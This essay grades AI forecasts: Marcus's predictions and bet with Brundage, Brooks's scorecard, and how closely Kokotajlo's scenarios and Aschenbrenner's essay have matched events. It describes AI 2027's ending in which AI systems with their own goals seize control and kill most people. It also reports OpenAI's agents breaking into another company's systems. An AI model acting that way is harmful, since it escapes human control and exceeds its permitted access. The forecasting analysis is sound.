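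**Robots.** The best evidence comes from the manufacturers, because they admit doubts despite having an interest in claiming success. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that many heads of humanoid robot companies thought their own industry was overhyped. In August 2026, Rodney Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids, but he also co-founded the company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

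**New approaches.** World models are systems that learn how their surroundings behave. The year's biggest results in mathematics were arguably neurosymbolic, because a language model proposed arguments and Lean, a conventional proof-checking program, tested them. If those results count as neurosymbolic, Marcus was right about the method. However, they weaken his claim that the language models at the core of these systems had reached diminishing returns.

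**Investors.** Marcus allowed for valuations to "go up before they fall", so a rise in prices can't refute him. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of confidence that began a year earlier. *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, Stephan's February interview for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, takes its title from Marcus's warning that investors will lose a great deal of money. That may happen, but the headline doesn't include a date by which to test the prediction.

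A pessimist can state such a view much more precisely. The bet described in *our bet on whether the ai market will crash* (between two other people, one of whom happens to be called Marcus) defines a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three events:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

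The pessimist staked $5,000 against $25,000, so he needed only about a 17% chance of winning to break even on average. He has effectively lost, because Nvidia earned $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, more than ten times the threshold.

**Politics.** The backlash did grow. By the end of September, a Senate investigation of OpenAI was under way and an official at the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters. Marcus didn't say what would make AI "an election issue", and a few candidates' advertisements would satisfy a loose reading but not a strict one. Trump had not distanced himself by the end of September, and on the 29th he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

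In his last prediction, Marcus wrote that he expected to be less accurate than in 2025 because the field had become more open-minded. This protects him slightly. The list is so short that one miss would put him below 94%, and he could then claim to have predicted the lower accuracy.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tests Marcus's views much better than his annual lists do. It uses ten tasks instead of a definition of AGI. Under the terms the two men agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

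Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025 and 14.5% in November. At 17%, his expected loss is about $16,000.

Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus's choice would do nearly as much good as his own, he has little to lose beyond embarrassment. His acceptance of the bet is therefore weaker evidence of 91% confidence than it would be if winning let him keep his money.

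Marcus and Brundage chose four tasks at the level of an ordinary adult, two at the level of an expert and four at the limits of the most capable people.

| Task | Level | Late-2026 evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh and explain the plot and characters | Ordinary | Plausible, since models handle images and sound |
| Do the same for new novels, reading between the lines | Ordinary | Plausible; Metaculus forecasters gave it 99% by 2030 |
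| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary | Unclear; models still invent facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary | Fairly strong |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Mostly against |
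| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Exceptional | Weak evidence against |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | Weak evidence against |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Exceptional | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Exceptional | Strong |

On **video games**, Ajeya Cotra judged that AI could play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. GPT-6 Astra also scored at least 62.7% on the unfamiliar interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3. AI has not matched a top player at Slay the Spire 2, but the task requires only the basics of a game. It requires them for "almost any" game, however, which is a broad claim to establish.

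Few human programmers meet the standard of "reliably" writing "bug-free" **code**. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users. The **legal** evidence is indirect, because the best model's 12% on GDPx is an average over eleven fields, including law, and is weak evidence about any one of them.

The task on **proofs** is probably the closest of the hardest four. An OpenAI model took 17 hours to put its own Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, though the bet is about proofs that people have published. The task also became easier after Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, objected to its original form. It now covers only proofs whose background is already in formal libraries, or within reach of them after a little extra reading, and requires success on all 20 papers. Litt has since conceded his own bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a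 prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (August 2026). This was apparently his bet with Tamay Besiroglu.

**Books and screenplays** have the least evidence. The nearest comparison is with story games. Both AI models that helped Cotra with her research rated AI as clearly not yet as good as the human work she had named. This comparison is limited because it covers games rather than novels, and relies on one person's favourites rather than a prize jury's judgement.

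Marcus wins if AI fails at least three of the tasks. He would therefore win even if AI did all six of the easier tasks and the one on proofs, but could not produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Readers of Marcus's announcement noticed this, and one told him he had probably got a good deal, because almost no human could do any of the three.

Discovery looks like Brundage's best chance, but it would be hard to judge. The rules require "little or no human involvement", which excludes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Levent Alpöge steered it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had less human help, but its origin is disputed and mathematicians have learned little from it, so it is not obviously paradigm-shifting. The bet also suggests a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. OpenAI allegedly spent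 $15 million on the problem, which would be about 15 times the suggested dollar limit.

The judges, whom both men must agree on, have wide discretion and may take months. They are supposed to decide whether a task is feasible, and not to fail it merely because nobody has tried it. Marcus's tally in September 2026, that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten, is therefore a poor guide to their decision. It also came before most of the autumn's results in mathematics. A generous panel today might accept four or five tasks and a strict one perhaps one or none, so Marcus remains the favourite, but his margin depends heavily on who sits on the panel.

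### Brooks's thirty-two-year scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, some add a year by which he predicts the event will happen, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

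In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic in 2018. He compares them with 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of those were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none came true, even late. Brooks both chose the list and judged it, but his own predictions about self-driving cars were clearly better than the executives'.

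"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right, because they stay true if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". Scoring only whether the event came too early would give him full credit and ignore the size of his error.

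Predictions that set both an earliest and a latest date are a fairer test. Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, but not before 2022. One of the two companies in the business has paused its flights for two years and the other is still building new vehicles, so his 2026 date was too early.

His best result in AI also has two limits. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it already existed. Language models became that thing in 2023, and the key paper behind them dates from June 2017. But Brooks had no idea that it would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI. He deserves credit for judging how fast research ideas spread, but anyone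 relying on his prediction would not have known what to prepare for.

Brooks also judged one of his own AI predictions too optimistic. He had expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. In January 2026 he ruled that they hadn't, because a language model's memory was limited to the text it was given. But by then chatbots could carry over information from earlier conversations, so a more generous judge might have called the prediction partly true.

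Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the hardest to judge. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Google's sister company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. Brooks put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that resembles what companies promised but still depends on people behind the scenes. Waymo's cars send requests to remote staff when the software can't resolve a situation. During a power cut in December 2025, they sent so many requests at once about traffic lights that had gone out that stationary cars blocked intersections across the city.

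The distinction is real, because remote staff cost money and can be overwhelmed. But Brooks drops it in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (August 2026), where he allows Waymo's kind of service to count towards another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. That prediction will probably hold either way, since Waymo planned to be in only ten by the end of 2026. But if the same service counts in both places, his 2032 prediction was about eight years too late. That would be his largest known error in the pessimistic direction, and he doesn't record it as an error on his own scorecard.

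In the August revision, Brooks also scored seven predictions before their dates, which leaves 19 open, none due before 2030. He marked six of the seven as correct and the one about suborbital flights as too optimistic. In two of the six, he predicted that before 2028 companies would not deploy robots that can carry a package from a van into a house, or robots that can help an old person with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. He is very likely right, since nobody has convincingly demonstrated either, but a fair scorer would leave both open until the end of 2027. The new tables also omit his yearly comments, so readers have to go back through the older posts to check how he reached a verdict.

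Brooks has added five predictions for the ten years to 2036, which are less specific than his earlier ones. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands", though he accepts that it may improve markedly. He also expects language models to need a lot of surrounding software to constrain them. He gives no measure for testing either prediction, and almost everyone in the industry already agrees with the second.

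### LeCun and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He led AI research at Meta until late 2025 and then founded a company to build world models. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still called language models "not a viable path".

One of Yann LeCun's more specific claims failed quickly. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such obvious things down. Chatbots were answering questions like this correctly by the following year. LeCun's defenders can reply that a correct answer does not show an understanding of physics, and the slow progress of robots gives them some support. But his prediction was about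 what the models would fail to learn from text, and they learned enough to answer.

At Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that within three to five years people would stop using the current type of language model as the central part of AI systems. That period ends between January 2028 and January 2030, so the forecast is still open. As of late 2026, the leading systems still have language models at their centre, although companies have added more tools around them. His broader claim can't be tested until somebody builds human-level AI, and even then people may argue about whether a language model with a proof checker, a memory and a simulator attached still counts as one.

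Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a much milder sceptic. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists him as an "architecture skeptic", next to Musk's date of the end of 2026. His main reason was that agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee or an intern, because they lacked skills such as learning continually on the job. According to R&D World, he has also noted that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems".

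Nothing has tested Karpathy's ten-year forecast yet, but his view of current coding agents changed quickly. In the October interview, he said they were of little use for his own project. In January 2026, he wrote that agents' share of his coding had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", but its definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, and the agents' success rates fall well short of what most employers would expect of an intern. Karpathy may therefore have underestimated how much agents would improve in the two months after the interview, but his ten-year forecast could still be right.

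## How closely have detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 matched events?

Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios correctly predicted much of what happened in the years before 2026. On most measures, events have moved more slowly than the later scenario, AI 2027, predicted. Its most famous prediction, an intelligence explosion during 2027, can't be checked yet.

A scenario forecast is a story about the future with dates attached. The writer describes the next year as plausibly as possible, then writes the following year as if those events had happened. The detail gives readers many claims to check, but it also makes the whole story unlikely to come true. If a story makes 35 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. One wrong detail is almost no evidence against a scenario. The number of failed claims and their importance matter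 more.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can leave a scenario with too few surprises, as Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary each month. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises.

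### "What 2026 Looks Like", year by year

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He reviewed it in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026) for the magazine *Asterisk*.

For 2022, he expected the big AI companies to turn their language models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic. ChatGPT fits that description, though it handled only text at first and he had expected images and video as well.

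For 2023, he expected "insane" hype, training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue to recover them within about a year. Collier points out that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, and that few people predicted this in 2021.

The predictions for **2024** include the most misses. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage, but it got worse. He expected American export controls on chips in 2024, but the US imposed them in late 2022. He also expected models that wrote notes to themselves to often drift into gibberish, but OpenAI's reasoning models made that method work by the end of the year. His largest error was about propaganda. He thought AI-driven campaigns would boost much of the political content Americans read, and that companies would train chatbots to nudge users' opinions. He now says he "basically missed this", though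 he admits that nobody outside the companies and bot farms has good data. The post also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election.

For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. Meta's program Cicero did so in late 2022, though he recalls that its success depended on opponents not knowing they faced a machine. He was right that companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He was also right that safety researchers would set traps to see whether AI behaved treacherously, and that the results would be confusing.

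For 2026, he wrote that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots. This was right, though slightly too low, as he now puts the number in the billions. He expected assistants to learn their skills by playing games, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He also expected the internet to split into political territories, each with its own software and censorship, which hasn't happened.

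Jonny Spicer graded the first three years independently in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. Scott Alexander was more enthusiastic in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listing the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Alexander had helped to write AI 2027, so he had a reason to promote Kokotajlo's record.

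Kokotajlo's forecasting skill is hard to judge from this record because there is no rival story to compare it with. He anticipated this in 2021 and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that did better. The published part also stops before his most extreme claims. In a later comment, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished 2027 chapter, with a singularity between 2027 and 2029. His median date for transformative AI at the time was about 2029.

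### What happens in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain.

| When | What happens in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them |
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast |
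| Mid-2026 | China's government pulls its AI projects together |
| End of 2026 | The speed-up reaches 1.9 times; the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue |
| Early 2027 | AI automates coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, and a committee votes on whether to slow down |
| 2028 to 2030 | AI-run factories and robots transform the economy |

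The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI systems with their own goals gain control of nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design and, with some luck, stays in control. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

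### The most likely year and the median

The year in AI 2027's title was roughly the one its authors considered most likely for AGI, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% in later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. A critic who says in January 2028 that the authors "expected" AGI in 2027 will be mistaking the most likely year for the median.

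Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines, expected such a coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

The AI 2027 team has since revised its dates several times and changed the milestone. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

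| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | AGI in 2027 | — |
| April 2025 | Somewhat after 2027 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | Slightly earlier again |
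| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The move to later dates attracted more attention than it deserved. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), based on a Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, with coding automated in the early 2030s and superintelligence arriving in 2034. The coding date reflected Lifland's view more than Kokotajlo's. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men had made their forecasts earlier by more than a year.

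Elon Musk's deadlines since 2024 have only moved later, while these forecasts have moved in both directions. This movement suggests that the authors respond to evidence, but it also shows how little evidence it takes to change their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 23% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's median date for this was November 2028, a month before his median for a superhuman AI researcher, even though the researcher should come first.

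A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, shows why the dates are so unstable. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

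However, the starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the excess over 1 needs about nine doublings, and the date moves to 2030. Starting from four, the average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey, it needs only about 2.7 doublings, and the date is roughly September 2027.

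### How the authors graded 2025

For each measurable prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule. The idea is to compare two waiting times:

Pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. Its valuation rose at about 42% of the scenario's pace (2.5/6), close to Lifland's figure of 44%.

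| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Depends on which curve is used | | 66% or 104% |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | About where the scenario began | 17% |
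| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run | Near 100% for most |

The authors then averaged the results within each category. Lifland said the value and revenue predictions averaged 80%, and the 116% for revenue can be worked out from that figure. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. They preferred this to averaging all 15 predictions because seven were about computing power. They thought the main uncertainty was how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it companies would buy.

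AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points to 85%, but they rose only 2.5 points to 74.5%. Respondents to a separate one-year forecasting survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark. Faulty tests may have made 85% nearly unreachable for a model that solved the problems honestly, but 74.5% was still well below that ceiling.

The time horizon has two figures because the original graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as a corrected curve from the same 2025 model. Readers who had relied on the published graph would reasonably use the lower figure.

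The scenario may match events less closely on that measure by the end of 2026, when the corrected curve implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring was about four hours. Even if the horizon doubled every four months from May, it would reach only about 14 hours in December.

### Why the speed-up scored only 17%

After publishing, the authors decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping with AI research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its beginning, so the 17% doesn't mean that AI research sped up at 17% of the predicted rate.

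In a hypothetical example, a scenario has AI making research 1.2 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast nine months later. Revised estimates then conclude that AI actually gave no speed-up at the start and made research 1.25 times as fast after nine months. The scenario passes 1.25 after 1.5 months, so the pace is 1.5 months out of nine, or 17%. But the speed-up actually grew by 0.25, which is 83% of the predicted 0.30.

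The lower figure better measures how far events were behind schedule, and the higher figure better measures how fast they were moving. If only the starting point was wrong, the delay should stay roughly constant and the measured pace should recover on its own over time.

### Events that a pace can't measure

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's unquantified claims for 2025 to be on schedule. Agents appeared, and advertisements showed them booking trips, but few people used them. Coding agents did much better, as predicted. AI 2027 had predicted that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real leader's advantage at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer occur without deliberate prompting. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler",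 which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a potential counterexample because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it.

The predictions for mid-2026 fared worse. As far as the authors knew, China's government hadn't merged its AI projects. They had placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones. One index suggested a gap of about four months, but the authors doubted it because China seemed to have no model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. In the scenario, OpenBrain is by then secure against criminal gangs and its own disgruntled employees. The authors judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

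### Why the estimate rose in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the authors estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace overall, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. Progress explains part of the increase. By spring, AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and the top company's value had nearly reached the $1 trillion that the scenario projected for April.

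The list of measures also changed. The authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. They didn't grade the prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data. They also began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside the companies and how much it helps people using public models. Retiring old predictions is reasonable when measuring current progress, but it means the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated.

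AI 2027's worst miss in August was public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey chosen to measure it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that their impression came from people who already care about AI, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed even the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over his impression. He also relayed a suggestion that public awareness shouldn't affect an estimate of technical progress. Leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace, though anyone grading the whole scenario should still count the miss.

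### Critics of the grading

One outside critic argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures with little connection to AI's real abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The critic thought the most important prediction was the speed-up of AI research, which was doing worst. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered with the explanation about the starting point. They added that revenue, which was ahead of schedule, is fairly direct evidence of what AI can do for customers.

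Other readers distrust revenue as a measure of AI progress. A company can sell more of an existing model without getting closer to one that can work on its own, and some sales depend on financing from chip suppliers. Competition can also push prices down while models improve. The authors accept that revenue depends on more than a model's ability, and they give it less weight than how much AI speeds up coding. But that speed-up is much harder to observe. One reader pointed out that in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, employees' estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

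Another objection is that making programmers 20 times as fast doesn't show that a company could do without them. The reply on the AI Futures Project's blog was that AI takes over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair sign of how much work remains for people. That is plausible for writing code but less plausible for deciding what to build, which programmers still do at companies where AI writes most of the code.

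Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction. A more specific criticism is that the scenario combines a prediction that AI will improve steadily until early 2027 with a prediction that it will then leap, within months, from doing well on tests to replacing most office workers. Correctly predicting the steady improvement is weak evidence that the leap will happen.

### What a slow pace means for a feedback loop

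AI 2027 has the intelligence explosion running from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first calculated that at 65% of its pace the explosion would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

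This method assumes that the feedback loop slows down by the same proportion as everything before it. Suppose the scenario's first round of self-improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then add up to 12 months. If the first round really takes eight months, the pace looks like 75%, but the total depends on how quickly the later rounds shrink:

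| Each round compared with the one before | Total time if the first takes eight months |
| --- | --- |
| 30% as long | About 11 months |
| 50% as long | 16 months |
| 80% as long | 40 months |
| Equally long or longer | No explosion |

The same 75% pace is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion that finishes earlier than in the scenario, or with no explosion. A pace below 100% does suggest that the early milestones will come late. But it can't show how much AI will speed up its own development, because most of the evidence so far comes from a period when people did most of the research.

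That is why Lifland and colleagues reacted so strongly to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which fits counting the 80% on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They judged this to be five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario gives a 1.9-fold speed-up for the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software research. Overall progress also depends on chips, so it would speed up by less.

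In nine months, AI's contribution to research went from the slowest of the scenario's measures to ahead of schedule. Some of that change is probably real, but much of it may reflect the difficulty of estimating AI's contribution. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and actual progress would probably still be behind the scenario.

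The AI 2027 team's dates are now also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Until August, the team had been unclear about this, and some members had assumed no deliberate slowdown while their published notes implied the opposite. If companies or governments do slow AI down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would remain untested.

### The dated claims in "Situational Awareness"

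Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It extends trend lines instead of telling a story month by month, so it has fewer details to check than AI 2027.

His best-known claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", by which he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He reasoned that models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary school pupil in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimated that hardware growth and better algorithms were each roughly tripling effective computing power every year, so he expected another jump of similar size by 2027. That date hasn't passed, and a miss wouldn't disprove a claim that AGI was plausible. A stricter version, that AI will do this work without human supervision by the end of 2027, remains open.

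Aschenbrenner suggested that a large technology company could reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue around mid-2026. He started from $10 billion in early 2025 and assumed that revenue would double every six months, an extrapolation he called very naive. It implies about $40 billion by early 2026, roughly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is below $100 billion but only about two months behind the trend he assumed. The comparison is approximate because Aschenbrenner had in mind companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI as part of many other products.

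Readers of *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation of Aschenbrenner's essay, complained that it neglected his claims about US-China competition. One thought China's spending on AI was tiny compared with America's, and that its government was holding back its own companies by delaying imports of Nvidia chips. If so, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* made a similar mistake in predicting that China would treat AI as an urgent race.

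Aschenbrenner's predictions were most accurate for computing clusters. He expected the largest training cluster to draw about one gigawatt of power around 2026, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. But companies don't necessarily use all that power to train one model. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no training run by the end of 2025 had been substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Aschenbrenner also predicted a ten-gigawatt cluster around 2028, which would require about a tenfold increase in two years.

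## Do individuals predict worse than forecasting groups, and in which direction do they err?

Individuals whose predictions attract attention have mostly expected too much of AI too soon, while forecasting groups have more often underestimated it, at least on benchmarks and revenue. But the two have rarely answered the same questions, and much of the difference may come from which predictions people collect.

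### Collections of individual predictions

In her yearly review for 2025, Jessica Taylor (jessicata) graded eleven predictions about that year, including one by Elon Musk about AI smarter than any human and one by Dario Amodei about code. She judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false to some degree, and concluded that most of them had overestimated AI.

Some of the clearest misses came from online commentators. @chatgpt21 predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, about twice the 37.2% that the best model achieved. Victor Taelin, who runs a software company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the same date. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. That didn't happen, and in 2025 he wrote that AGI was "coming in 2026, more likely than not". David Patterson saw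 "zero chance" that AI capable of doing all jobs would fail to arrive by the end of 2026, a forecast that logarithmic scoring will penalize infinitely if it is wrong.

Nine of the eleven graded predictions were that something would happen, and none of those was fully correct. The other two were that AI would fall short. Gary Marcus was right that no system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. Taylor was wrong to expect that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle. Predictions that AI will do something by a given date can err only by being too optimistic, and predictions that it won't can err only by being too pessimistic, so the balance of errors depends heavily on how many of each kind a collector includes. Taylor gives a similar warning about her own list, because people who make notable predictions about the near future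 are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon.

Some of her verdicts are also debatable. Brundage predicted that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would arrive in 2025, and she graded this prediction "likely false". However, he was predicting what AI could do, not that a disaster would happen. OpenAI's rating of the risk that its models would help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons rose from medium to high during 2025. A more generous judge might call his prediction partly true.

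Good forecasters can also predict events too early. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, thought it "very likely" that a data centre drawing at least one gigawatt would be fully operational before mid-2026. He was narrowly wrong, as the largest data centre that Epoch AI listed in September drew about 946 megawatts.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made and graded one-year predictions since 2018. According to its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), 33 of the 69 graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses, though ten are too few to show a decline.

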